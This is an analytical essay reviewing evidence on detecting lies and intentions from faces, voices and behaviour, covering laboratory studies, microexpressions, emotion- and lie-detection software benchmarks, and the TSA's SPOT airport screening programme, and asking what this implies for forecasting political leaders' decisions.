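The most direct defence of body language is *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States* by Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), who argue that critics have concluded too much from the 2003 review. Most of the experiments it covered involved trivial lies with no consequences, it assessed each behaviour separately, and hardly any of the studies measured complete facial expressions of emotion. In their view, the review established only that single behaviours rarely reveal low-stakes lies. They list more than a dozen later studies in which combinations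 of behaviours distinguished liars from truth-tellers, and some older ones with high accuracy, such as 85 per cent in a 1985 experiment.

Matsumoto and Wilson are right about the limits of the review. The positive studies are harder to assess because, as they acknowledge, an equation built from many behaviours and few people will fit its own data well. They conclude cautiously that no behaviour corresponds one-to-one with lying, and that anger during kind words may mean only that the speaker disliked the question. They recommend using such signs to decide what to ask next. A diplomat could follow this advice while talking with a leader, but an analyst who has only a recording could not.

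Both authors disclose in the paper that they work for Humintell, a company that provides research and training on behavioural signs of deception. This connection is a good reason to want replications by researchers who have no financial interest in the findings, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

Some of the more precise measurements, which software could make in large quantities, may turn out to be useful. Vrij and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, describe an experiment in which liars and truth-tellers smiled equally often, but truth-tellers' smiles more often involved the muscles around the eyes. In other experiments, liars held eye contact for slightly longer stretches than truth-tellers, apparently to check whether the interviewer believed them. Yet a smile that doesn't involve the muscles around the eyes would be a poor sign of a lie on its own, since few winning judo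 fighters smiled with their eyes even in moments of triumph.

### High stakes and difficult settings

Supporters of the leakage theory expect laboratory studies to understate how visible important lies are, because a student who lies about a film for course credit risks nothing, unlike a leader who lies about an invasion. They find some evidence in a 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues, which separated studies by motivation. When liars were highly motivated, the effect of lying was d = 0.35 for nervousness and d = 0.59 for vocal pitch. When motivation was low, neither effect differed statistically from zero. Matsumoto and Wilson quote a 2012 article by Frank and Svetieva that cites these figures as a sign that higher stakes make lies easier to detect.

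Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis is a broader test because it measures how well all the cues together predict lying. The correlation was 0.55 for highly motivated liars, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for those with no special motivation. It was 0.55 for lies with strong emotion and 0.51 for lies without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 16 highly motivated groups were mostly people in real criminal investigations, such as suspects covering up a crime, rather than students playing a game. Sixteen groups is a small sample, but the results show no sign of the large improvement that the leakage theory requires.

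The likely explanation is that high stakes affect honest people too. Someone falsely accused of murder has good reason to be frightened. Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly wanted to be believed looked more deceptive, and Hartwig and Bond's description of this result adds that it held whether or not the speakers were lying. In a crisis, an analyst could easily mistake an honest leader's fear of being disbelieved for a sign of bad faith.

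The other person in the room can also change how someone behaves. In an experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, a mock police officer fidgeted with his fingers during half of his interviews and kept them still in the rest. When he fidgeted, both innocent and guilty suspects moved their fingers more, and observers who watched the recordings thought they were more deceptive. At a summit, a host who fidgets might make an honest guest look evasive.

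Studying real cases doesn't easily avoid these problems, because it is harder for researchers to establish who is lying. Vrij and colleagues give the example of a field study of 60 suspects, which an American interrogation manual cites in support of its method. The study's researchers didn't know which suspects were lying.

### Microexpressions

Ekman thought that microexpressions, which are split-second facial movements, reveal concealed emotions. Software would be well suited to detecting them because it can examine every frame of a video. However, no peer-reviewed journal had published a test of microexpressions as signs of lying when DePaulo and colleagues wrote their 2003 review.

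In the first experiment, which Porter and ten Brinke reported in 2008, volunteers were filmed as they looked at emotional pictures and either responded genuinely or showed a false emotion. Vrij and colleagues report that microexpressions appeared in only 14 of the video fragments, or 2 per cent, so even a program that detected every one would have found nothing in the other fragments. They also report that six of the 14 came from people who were responding truthfully.

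Later experiments by the same group were little more encouraging. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, whom Matsumoto and Wilson quote at length, report that microexpressions did not distinguish genuine from feigned remorse, or honest from deceptive televised appeals for the return of missing relatives. Half of the people making these appeals had murdered the relative. The appeals resemble a leader's situation more closely than most laboratory work does, because the speakers faced a camera, a large audience and terrible consequences if they failed. The researchers also knew who was guilty. Matsumoto and Wilson count the same appeals as evidence that ordinary facial expressions differ between liars and truth-tellers. If they are right, the useful information was in expressions visible without slowing down the film.

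Matsumoto and Wilson think that the early experiments used the wrong definition of a microexpression. Researchers had defined it as lasting a twenty-fifth of a second, a figure nobody had verified. In an experiment published in 2018, Matsumoto and Hwang tried upper limits from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Expressions shorter than 0.2 seconds were very rare. Those lasting up to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds were more common, and they did distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

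This is the best result for microexpressions so far, but it also changes the claim. Half a second is close to 0.67 seconds, the shortest duration that earlier research found for ordinary spontaneous expressions. The researchers also tested several limits in one experiment, so other laboratories should choose one limit in advance and see whether the result holds.

### Lies about planned acts

The 2018 experiment also matters because its lies concerned the future. The researchers gave some participants a harmful plan. All participants then went through a short interview like one at a security checkpoint, and those with a plan had to lie about it. The researchers compared each person's face during questions that everyone could answer honestly with their face during questions about their intentions. Negative expressions, such as fear, anger and contempt, became more frequent in the liars and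 less frequent in the truth-tellers.

This personal baseline answers one common objection, since both sets of questions came from the same interview. Police trainers often recommend comparing a suspect's behaviour during small talk and during questioning, but Vrij and colleagues point out that an innocent person's behaviour may also change when the subject turns to a crime. An analyst who compared a president's manner at a trade fair and at a crisis press conference would have the same problem. A fairer comparison would need statements on an equally tense subject that the analyst knew to be honest.

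It is less clear that the experiment detected an intention. Everyone who had a harmful plan was also lying, and everyone without one was telling the truth, so the extra expressions could have come from the lying alone. Researchers could separate the two by adding people who lie about something harmless and people who admit to their plan. The average number of negative expressions was also below two in every condition, which is very little evidence for judging one person. Matsumoto and Hwang reported in 2020 that clusters of nonverbal behaviour also distinguished truths from lies about harmful plans. In that experiment, though, the liars felt more emotional than the truth-tellers, so an honest but agitated traveller might have looked much like a liar.

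### From a reaching hand to a policy decision

Observers can sometimes recognize much simpler intentions that involve no lie. In *Decoding Intentions from Movement Kinematics* (2016), Cavallo and colleagues recorded people reaching for a bottle either to drink or to pour from it. Observers watched clips that ended when the hand touched the bottle and guessed what the person would do next. They could do better than chance, and their accuracy depended on how much the two movements differed in details such as wrist height and how wide the hand opened.

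This works because the reach is part of the act. Someone about to pour has to hold the bottle in a way that allows pouring. The observers also knew there were only two possibilities, and the person had about a second to change their mind. Researchers could repeat the act many times and see the outcome immediately, which is ideal for building and testing a statistical model.

Predicting a decision to invade or to impose sanctions has none of these advantages. Signing an order in March doesn't require a president to hold his shoulders in a particular way in January. He may be considering a dozen options, including some that the analyst hasn't thought of, and his ministers, generals and allies can all alter the outcome. He will make the decision only once, so there is no series of similar cases to learn from. A camera might well show whether he is reaching for his glass to drink or to move it.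 In an invasion, the equivalent of that reach is the movement of fuel, ammunition and field hospitals towards the border, because an army needs them in place before it can attack.

### Lies and changes of mind

Even a perfect lie detector could not fully predict what leaders will do. Hartwig and Bond define deception as an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver considers false, so whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes at the time. A leader who sincerely promises not to raise tariffs and then raises them six months later, after losing an election, has broken his promise, but he did not lie when he made it.

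Central-bank governors are a good example because they often have to deny that they will devalue the currency. The table shows invented numbers for 100 such denials.

| Governor's plan at the time of the denial | Later devalues | Does not devalue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to devalue, so the denial is a lie | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Has no such plan, so the denial is sincere | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

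A perfect lie detector would flag all 10 lies and nothing else. An investor who treated each flag as a forecast of devaluation would be right 8 times out of 10, but would miss 12 of the 20 devaluations. Those 12 governors were sincere, and devalued only when their reserves ran low or a new government overruled them. Looking more closely at their faces on the day of the denial would not have helped, because they had not yet planned to devalue.

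Signs of deception could point to war if a leader denies planning an attack, but if he threatens one, they could mean that he is bluffing and the danger is lower than his words suggest. Leaders can also mislead without lying, for instance by saying that every option remains open when they have privately chosen one but could still change their minds. A foreign minister may sincerely deny a plan that the president has kept from him, in which case correctly judging him honest would give false reassurance about what his government will do.

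## Tests of emotion-recognition and lie-detection software

Software might read faces better than the volunteers in these experiments did, because it can weigh hundreds of measurements at once. But it is trained and tested on examples that somebody has labelled "angry" or "lying", so an accuracy figure means little unless we know who chose the labels and how.

### Where the labels come from

Makers of emotion databases label their videos in several ways, according to *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*. Often, raters pick an emotion from a fixed list of 6 to 24. Sometimes a few experts annotate the clips, and the researchers report how well they agree. Some teams code the facial movements instead. Others ask the people in the videos how they felt, which is the only one of these methods that doesn't rely only on appearance.

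Two widely used databases label emotions in different ways. For one, a psychologist at Binghamton University told 78 people to act out each of the six basic emotions, so the label "anger" means that the person was told to look angry. For the other, students at the University of Texas at Dallas watched ten minutes of film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions. The students' reactions were real, but the database's creators selected clips of those reactions and used their own judgment to label the emotion in each.

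Suppose raters judge whether the people in a set of clips are angry, and they are right about 70 per cent of the clips. A program agrees with the raters on 90 per cent of the clips, and its disagreements are random. It is therefore right about anger in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent, of the clips. If its makers improve it until it always agrees with the raters, its published accuracy, which measures that agreement, rises from 90 to 100 per cent, but it is still right about anger in only 70 per cent of the clips.

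A program can sometimes be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data, because their careless mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. But it will reproduce mistakes that most of them share, such as labeling every scowl as anger.

### Emotion software from 2020 to 2026

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, ran 937 short videos from these two databases through eight commercial systems, including Microsoft's, and asked 14 people to label the same videos. The people chose the database's label 72 per cent of the time. The systems averaged 54 per cent and ranged from 48 to 62. The best two came close to the human observers on posed expressions, but most systems did worse on spontaneous ones.

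These figures provide little evidence of how well the software recognises anger, the emotion an analyst in a crisis might most want to detect, because only 3 of the 470 spontaneous clips were labelled "anger". Another 196 were labelled "happiness", so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 42 per cent on these clips.

Software is also less accurate on subtle expressions. In an earlier experiment that Dupré and colleagues cite, software matched the label on 89 per cent of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones. Human accuracy fell much less, from 88 to 79 per cent.

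Newer programs match labels better. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, collects results on DFEW, a large set of film clips. Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose video model, scored 35 per cent without extra training. Emotion-LLaMA, a model adapted for emotions, scored 59 per cent before training on these clips and 77 per cent afterwards. The trained version recognised 93 per cent of the happy clips and 84 per cent of the angry ones, but only 44 per cent of the fearful ones and 3 per cent of those labelled as disgust.

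*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) tested 19 models on describing emotions freely rather than choosing from a short list. Models that used video scored 55.6 per cent, those that used text 54.8 per cent, and those that used sound 47.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because different models handled each kind of input. Still, transcripts of what people said were about as useful as video of them saying it, and governments already have transcripts of what leaders say.

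Published tests lag behind model releases. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since had successors. The latest general models may well match emotion labels better than any of these figures suggest.

### Racial differences and Microsoft's withdrawal

Most of the people in both databases that Dupré and colleagues used are White, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how accurate the systems are for anyone else. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, who studies information systems, compared two commercial systems, Microsoft's and the Chinese Face++, on about 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to White players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than White players who smiled just as much. Microsoft's system rated Black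 players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

Nobody recorded what the players felt. But Black players had no obvious reason to feel more contempt than White players in the same kind of photograph, so the most likely explanation is an error in the software.

Comparing a leader with his own past footage would cancel out a constant bias, but not one like Microsoft's, which varied with the expression. If a Black president's smile faded to a neutral look, his contempt score could rise more than a White president's would after the same movement, and an analyst could mistake the extra rise for a change of mood.

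In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face-analysis service. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had about a year to stop using it. The company said that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that inferences from faces may not carry over between uses, regions and demographic groups, and that the technology raises privacy concerns. Better scores on labelled pictures would not have settled the disagreement about emotions or the privacy concerns, and would have shown that the inferences carry over only if the scores held up across all those uses, regions and groups.

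### Lies in the courtroom

Lie-detection software needs labels that do not depend on how someone looks, and court trials seemed to provide them. In 2015 Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published a set of 121 clips from public trials, averaging 28 seconds each. They labelled 61 as deceptive and 60 as truthful, and the set became a standard test for video lie detectors.

In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues labelled clips of defendants as lies if the court found them guilty, and clips of witnesses at the same trials as truths. For a few suspects, they labelled denials of the crime as lies and answers about facts that the police had verified as truths. They also labelled testimony in favour of guilty suspects as lies, and statements by people whom courts had exonerated as truths.

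These labels are more reliable than a rater's impression, but they can still be wrong. Juries make mistakes, and the dataset includes people who were exonerated. A witness who vouches for a guilty friend may sincerely believe him innocent, and a guilty defendant may say many true things in a 28-second clip. Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be certain about every clip, so in later work they labelled each person instead, which gave them 24 deceptive and 35 truthful people.

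### When the program has met the speaker before

*Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports that the 2015 system classified 60 to 75 per cent of the courtroom clips correctly, compared with 62 per cent for human judges. The researchers tested the system on one clip at a time after training it on all the others, including any others of the same speaker.

*Deception Detection in Videos* (2017) points out that a lie-detection program can classify clips correctly by recognising the people in them. The clips show fewer than 60 people, many of whom either always lie or always tell the truth. If one defendant appears in four clips, all labelled deceptive, a program trained on three of them can get the fourth right by recognising her face, her glasses or the wall behind her, without learning anything about lying. The remedy is to keep all of a person's clips in either the training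 set or the test set.

Şen and colleagues did this by training on 58 people and testing on the one left out. Facial movements measured by OpenFace gave an accuracy of 54 to 62 per cent, depending on the learning method, while calling everyone truthful would have given 59 per cent. Automatic transcripts alone gave 72 per cent, and adding the face and voice raised this to 73 per cent. With only 59 people, the true accuracy of the combined system could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 83 per cent.

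Another version of the system, in which people coded the facial expressions by hand, did much better, reaching 81 per cent from the face alone. The coders may have seen more in poor courtroom video than OpenFace could. But the dataset includes famous trials, such as that of Jodi Arias, and coders who knew a verdict could have seen the expressions they expected.

The team also reports that the fully automatic system slightly outperformed three human judges, who averaged 72 per cent on full video. But each judge's score is a fraction of 13, such as 10 out of 13, which is impossible with 59 people. The judges may therefore have assessed a much smaller group.

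In a laboratory dataset called MU3D, each of the 80 participants recorded four clips, describing someone they liked and someone they disliked, each once honestly and once falsely. Because every participant lies in half of their clips, software cannot tell lies from truths by recognising the speaker.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained the same type of neural network on video from both datasets. It scored 82 per cent on the courtroom clips but 54 per cent on MU3D, where guessing would give 50. They suggest that the courtroom lies were unrehearsed and so showed more, while the laboratory speakers could mask theirs. The network may instead have learned to recognise individual speakers, which would explain the gap at least as well. They balanced lies and truths in each part of the data, but that alone does not prevent the same speaker from appearing in both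 the training and test clips. Şen and colleagues tested automatic face measurements on new people and got results well below 82 per cent, though their measurements were simpler.

Research on the voice has run into the same problem. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), programs that detected depression from the voice were much less accurate on speakers who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 62 to 67 per cent with sound features that barely revealed who was speaking, and well above that only when the features preserved the speaker's identity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that many studies of emotion in speech still split their recordings at random, so that the same actors appear in both training and test data.

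A test on new speakers can still be unfair, because the setting can also reveal the answer. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* (2026) compared programs meant to recognise post-traumatic stress disorder from faces in online videos with a program given only the background, with the person removed. On videos from unfamiliar sources, the face programs scored 0.84 to 0.89 and the background program 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 18 pairs of sources, the median advantage of using the face over the background was only 0.009. Using the interviewee's voice did better, and scored higher than a similar check on the sound production in all 18 pairs.

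The courtroom dataset could have the same weakness. Some of its clips come from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and these probably don't look like trial footage. Footage of leaders could certainly have this weakness too. If presidents tend to announce military action from behind a desk, a program trained on their speeches might learn to predict military action from the presence of a desk.

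### From one dataset to another

A stricter test is to train a program on one dataset and score it on another, with different people, cameras and kinds of lie. The difference would be even larger for an analyst who used a program trained on volunteers or game-show contestants to judge a head of government.

DOLOS, a dataset described in *Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2023), has made such tests more informative. Its clips come from a British comedy game show in which a contestant reads out a statement about their own life, the other team asks questions and guesses whether it is true, and the show then reveals the answer. The dataset contains 1,675 clips of 213 people from 84 episodes, far more people than the courtroom set.

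The labels are reliable for the statements but less so for individual clips, because every answer in a false round is labelled a lie. One contestant falsely claimed to have passed a toilet roll under a cubicle wall to Madonna, but said under questioning that they had gone to a nightclub where she was expected, which could have been true. The stakes are also low, since a contestant who fails to fool the other team only loses a round of a comedy show.

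The main program in the DOLOS paper combined face and voice and reached 65 per cent accuracy on the show's clips, where calling every clip a lie would give 54 per cent. When the researchers trained it on one sex and tested it on the other, it averaged 58 per cent. It did about as badly on other datasets, as the table shows. A year later, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) published a wider comparison, *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*. They trained programs on the courtroom clips, MU3D and Bag of Lies, in which 35 volunteers described pictures truthfully or falsely. They tested each program on the datasets it had not been trained on, and on clips from a game on an American talk show.

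| Test | Input | Accuracy within a dataset (%) | Accuracy on a different dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 comparison | Face images | 55 to 70 | 55 on average |
| Same | Action units, gaze and emotion scores | 55 to 63 | 55 on average |
| Same | Sound | 56 to 76 | 53 on average |
| Guo and colleagues, DOLOS paper | Face and voice | 65 | 58 on Bag of Lies, 56 on courtroom clips |

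The high scores from training and testing on the same dataset all come from the courtroom clips. On the two laboratory sets, none of these inputs alone scored above 58 per cent. When Guo and colleagues combined face and sound, the best average on datasets not used in training was 58.6 per cent. Training on several datasets raised it to 59.1 per cent, and a method designed to find signs of lying common to all of them raised it to 59.7 per cent. If liars showed the same visible signs everywhere, more varied training data should have helped more.

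The best cross-dataset result so far comes from a competition described in *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen teams trained programs on four datasets, including the courtroom clips, and submitted them for testing on unfamiliar material. The winning program scored 71.4 per cent. It turned OpenFace's measurements into written descriptions of the speaker's behaviour, such as how often they blinked, and gave these to a language model to interpret. The model's assessment was one of four inputs to the final decision.

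The result is much better than the 2024 averages, and it suggests that language models can make better use of facial measurements than smaller networks do. However, the runner-up reached only 57.6 per cent accuracy with an F1 of 7.7, which suggests that it gave nearly every clip the same answer. Zhu and colleagues describe DOLOS as the test set for the first stage but do not describe the data behind these final scores, so it is unclear how different the material was. Another team should test the winning program on several more datasets before anyone relies on the figure.

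Even if the figure holds, it is too low to identify lies reliably when they are rare. If the program were right about 71.4 per cent of both lies and truths, and the minister in the earlier example told 50 lies in 1,000 public statements, it would catch 36 of the lies and wrongly flag about 272 true statements. About 12 per cent of the statements it flagged would be lies, compared with 6 per cent for human judges.

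### General models as lie detectors

General models can label someone in a video as lying and give a written explanation. Miah and colleagues tested two of them, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, on silent clips without first training them for the task. The models scored 51 to 52 per cent on the courtroom clips and 50 per cent on MU3D. Training Qwen2-VL on similar clips raised its scores to 58 per cent on the courtroom clips and 52 per cent on MU3D.

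The models often described the scene accurately but got people's behaviour wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one woman as "calm and composed" and said she made few hand gestures, but human coders had recorded complex hand movements, raised eyebrows and repeated nods in the same clip. An analyst who received only the model's confident description would have no reason to doubt it.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did far better with courtroom transcripts, with an accuracy of nearly 80 per cent. This may be partly because its training data included the verdicts in some of the trials. One transcript labelled deceptive, for example, mentions the disappearance of someone called Laci, a detail from the widely reported Scott Peterson murder case. The choice of worked examples may have helped too. GPT-4o scored 72 per cent when given random examples from the dataset and 80 per cent when given the transcripts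 most similar to the one it was classifying, which could easily come from the same trial. Its accuracy was only 56 per cent on MU3D, whose speakers were not famous. Adding descriptions of the courtroom speakers' gestures to the transcripts improved its F1 score by only about 1.4 points.

Later work has trained general models to detect lies. *DecepGPT* (2026) beats GPT-4o without task-specific training by 6 to 7 percentage points on DOLOS, Bag of Lies and MU3D, but these are scores within each dataset, so they don't show how well it would work on new kinds of speaker. It also writes a report on the evidence for each verdict, and *DeceptionX* (2026) similarly treats lie detection as an explicit reasoning task. Such reports could help a reviewer catch obvious errors, like the missed hand movements, but they can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *DecepGPT* grades its reports partly with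 automatic measures of how closely the wording matches reference texts, and a report can match well even when its conclusion about the speaker is false.

### What better AI could fix

Better AI will probably solve much of the measurement problem. Miah and colleagues attribute part of the general models' failure to how few of the video's frames they processed. Qwen2-VL was originally trained on two frames a second, and the recommended setting for LLaVA-NeXT-Video is 16 frames for a whole clip, so both could easily miss an expression that lasts a third of a second. More computing power would let models process every frame. Newer models may also handle faint expressions, turned heads and poor footage better, and more varied training data could reduce the errors that differ by race.

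Emotion-recognition models should make better use of context. A model could match each of a minister's frowns to the sentence the interpreter had just finished, compare it with years of earlier footage, and take into account that talks had collapsed that morning. But a model, like a human analyst, might infer the minister's anger from the news alone and then cite his lowered brows as the reason. Running the same model with the face hidden would show how much the face added.

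Combining face, voice and words is likely to raise accuracy further, though in the courtroom tests on new people nearly all of the useful information came from the words. If the same is true of leaders, a system that analyzes video and sound might assess speeches accurately but add little to a careful reading of the transcript.

More capable models cannot make up for missing ground truth. The datasets described here contain actors' performances, raters' opinions, court verdicts and game-show answers, but none records what a head of government privately intended on the day of a speech. A model trained on them might learn something that also holds for presidents, but nobody could check this without cases in which a leader's intentions are known. AI could help find such cases by searching opened archives for evidence of what past leaders were planning on days they were filmed, though those records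 would rarely show what the leaders felt.

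## Screening travellers at airports and borders

Airport and border agencies have acted on judgements about people's intentions more openly than any foreign ministry has. For about ten years, American officers watched airline passengers for signs that they planned to do harm, and auditors published what this cost and whom the officers caught. The European Union later paid for software that was supposed to detect travellers' lies before they reached its borders.

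Reading a traveller is in some ways harder than reading a leader, because a screening officer sees a stranger for less than a minute and does not know how that person normally looks, while an analyst may have 20 years of film of a president. It is easier in that the officer can often check a suspicion within minutes by opening the traveller's bag. Someone who plans to attack a flight will also do so within hours, and needs no cabinet or ally to agree. If officers could not read intentions reliably under these conditions, that would be some evidence, though not conclusive, that forecasts about leaders are unreliable too, because the officers did not know how each traveller normally looks.

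### How SPOT worked

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, began testing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme in October 2003. The first trials, in New England, tested whether airports could run the programme, not whether it caught anyone dangerous. By 2012 about 3,000 officers worked on it at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost from 2007 to 2012 at about $900 million.

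Officers worked in pairs. They watched the queue, exchanged a few words with passengers and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA trained them to recognise 94 such signs and related indicators, including microexpressions, according to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026). The agency kept the list secret, but auditors later said it included how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are. The TSA thought an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger.

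Officers spent about 13 minutes questioning and searching each passenger whose points reached a threshold. They checked the passenger's papers and made casual conversation while looking for more signs. If the points reached a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police.

The officers judged each passenger against the others at the same checkpoint, so someone who is terrified of flying would stand out.

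TSA officers also applied the system very unevenly. GAO found that individual officers made from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of 2,199 took no part in any referral over two years. The airport where officers worked explained more of this variation than their experience or performance scores did. The TSA replied that airports have different kinds of passengers, which is plausible, but it could not supply the data to test this. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. By 2013 the TSA had not measured how often two officers would agree about the same passenger.

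The table shows what happened to the passengers whom officers picked out at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012.

| Outcome | Passengers | Share of all referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Officers questioned and searched them | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Officers then called the police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Police arrested them | 365 | 0.6% |

The reasons for arrest named in the TSA's database were false documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies, which looked for links to terrorism. But the TSA rarely, if ever, learned what those agencies found, so it had almost no way to know whether its officers had ever recognised the kind of person they were looking for.

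### The comparison with random selection

Any search of 61,000 people will turn up some drugs and forged papers, however the people are chosen. To find out whether the officers' judgement did better than random selection, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, hired the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation. From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports questioned and searched 71,589 randomly selected passengers. The researchers compared the results with those for 23,265 passengers whom officers had referred under SPOT in the same period. They counted a passenger as high-risk if officers found false papers or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest.

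The department's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* (2011) is dated 5 April. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the programme the next day. The hearing charter, printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Behavioral Science and Security* (2011), noted criticism that the department had deployed SPOT before validating it. Willis (2011), who managed the research for the department, presented the study's results in *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*. He told the subcommittee that SPOT was nine times more likely than random screening to identify a high-risk traveller.

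Even if that is right, nearly all of the people the officers picked out were harmless. The study estimated that 1 traveller in 750 was high-risk, and nine times that rate is still only 1.2 per cent. The officers also missed nearly all of the travellers who were high-risk by the study's definition. About 1.3 billion people passed through the SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and at 1 in 750, some 1.7 million of them would have been high-risk. Officers made perhaps 80,000 referrals in that time, and at 1.2 per cent they would have found about 1,000 high-risk travellers. X-ray machines and document checks presumably caught many of the others.

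GAO concluded that the comparison was unsound, and its most serious objection concerned arrests. Passengers chosen for their behaviour began the questioning with enough points to cross the first threshold, while randomly chosen passengers began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before the officers called the police. If, hypothetically, the thresholds were 6 and 10 points, a passenger chosen for behaviour would need at most 4 more points to meet a police officer, while a randomly chosen one might need all 10. Only passengers who met the police could be arrested, so the scoring alone would produce more arrests among those chosen for behaviour.

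The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger arrested had false papers or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of those arrested after a SPOT referral had neither. The police held them for outstanding warrants, drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry, and nobody finds a warrant without checking for one.

The officers also knew which passengers had been randomly selected and may have searched them less carefully. Airports volunteered for the study. They collected 61 per cent of the random sample between July and September, compared with 33 per cent of the SPOT cases, so the two groups partly came from different seasons. Instead of following the selection procedure, some officers called out a number such as "seven" and took the seventh passenger. Some airports, however, left out types of passenger who seemed unlikely to be dangerous,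 which would have made the random group look riskier and SPOT's advantage smaller. The ratio that a properly run study would have found is unknown.

A second part of the research tested individual signs using 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010, and reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When the auditors repeated the analysis on all the referrals, they found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out *not* to be high-risk. This is weak evidence against those 20 signs, because the auditors considered the data unreliable and everyone in the data had already been referred. A sign can be useful among all passengers and still look useless among those whom officers picked out for even more telling signs.

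GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, which used a better control group. Security officials followed up passengers chosen for their behaviour more often than randomly chosen ones, but no more often than passengers with similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the first result owed more to profiling than to observation of behaviour. The TSA could not easily rule this out for SPOT, because its referral database had no field for race. Five of the 25 officers interviewed said that profiling occurred at their airports.

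### Smugglers, false papers and hostile intent

The officers' successes would be weak evidence about hostile intent even if the comparison had been perfect. Smugglers are afraid of a search and people with warrants are afraid of the police, so an officer may detect their fear without learning whether they want to hurt anyone. Someone who plans to blow up an aircraft may be frightened for other reasons, or may be calm. Some people who carry a prohibited item have forgotten that it is in their bag.

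JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, made this criticism in a 2008 study for the Pentagon that GAO summarises. The group found no scientific evidence for using signs of fear or nervousness to infer future behaviour or intent. It wrote that programmes like SPOT wrongly counted catching drug smugglers and people with warrants as success at finding terrorists. It added that officers explained the odd behaviour after the event. An officer who finds cocaine may remember the passenger's stiff walk as a sign of guilt, even though dozens of other passengers with the same walk carried none.

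The same substitution could easily happen with leaders. A program might learn to predict from film which finance ministers are about to resign, because ministers under pressure look tired. That would be an achievement, but it would not be evidence that the program could tell which ministers were about to order a bank freeze. A test has to measure how well the program predicts the outcome the user cares about. For attacks on aircraft, this is almost impossible, because attackers are so rare that even 247,630 referrals might not include one.

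Airport data add to the laboratory studies of lying because they cover real passengers with real reasons to worry, and far more of them than any experiment. The data also expose problems that a laboratory would never reveal, such as officers who stop making referrals or managers who want more of them. But unlike in an experiment, nobody knew what most passengers intended, especially those who walked past unnoticed, so the programme's sensitivity to hostile intent remains unknown.

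### The department's reply and the end of SPOT

GAO recommended in 2013 that the TSA limit funding until it had valid evidence. The Department of Homeland Security refused, arguing that laboratory research revealed little about airports, that GAO had neglected what passengers say to officers, and that some supporting research was unpublished for security reasons. The first point is partly fair, as many of the experiments used students with little at stake. But if laboratory findings do not apply to airports, the department needed good evidence from airports, and the 2011 study was the best it had. Passengers were mostly interviewed after officers had chosen whom to question, and they did not have to answer. GAO had also read the research that the department supplied, including a classified review.

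The department also said that SPOT looked only for signs of simple emotions such as fear or stress, and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. According to its strategic plan, however, the programme "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". The narrower aim is easier to defend because officers would only be choosing whom to search, and the search would determine whether a traveller posed a threat. But the TSA would still have to show that nervousness was a better basis for choosing than chance, which the 2011 study failed to establish.

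The TSA later cut its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources in their support. GAO reviewed all the sources in *Aviation Security* (July 2017) and found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Only three contained valid research that applied to the signs for which the TSA had cited them. Those three supported 8 of the 36 signs, most of them with a single source, and left 28 with no valid evidence. The agency was therefore searching people because of these 28 signs without good reason to think they worked, although the lack of evidence does not prove that the signs were useless.

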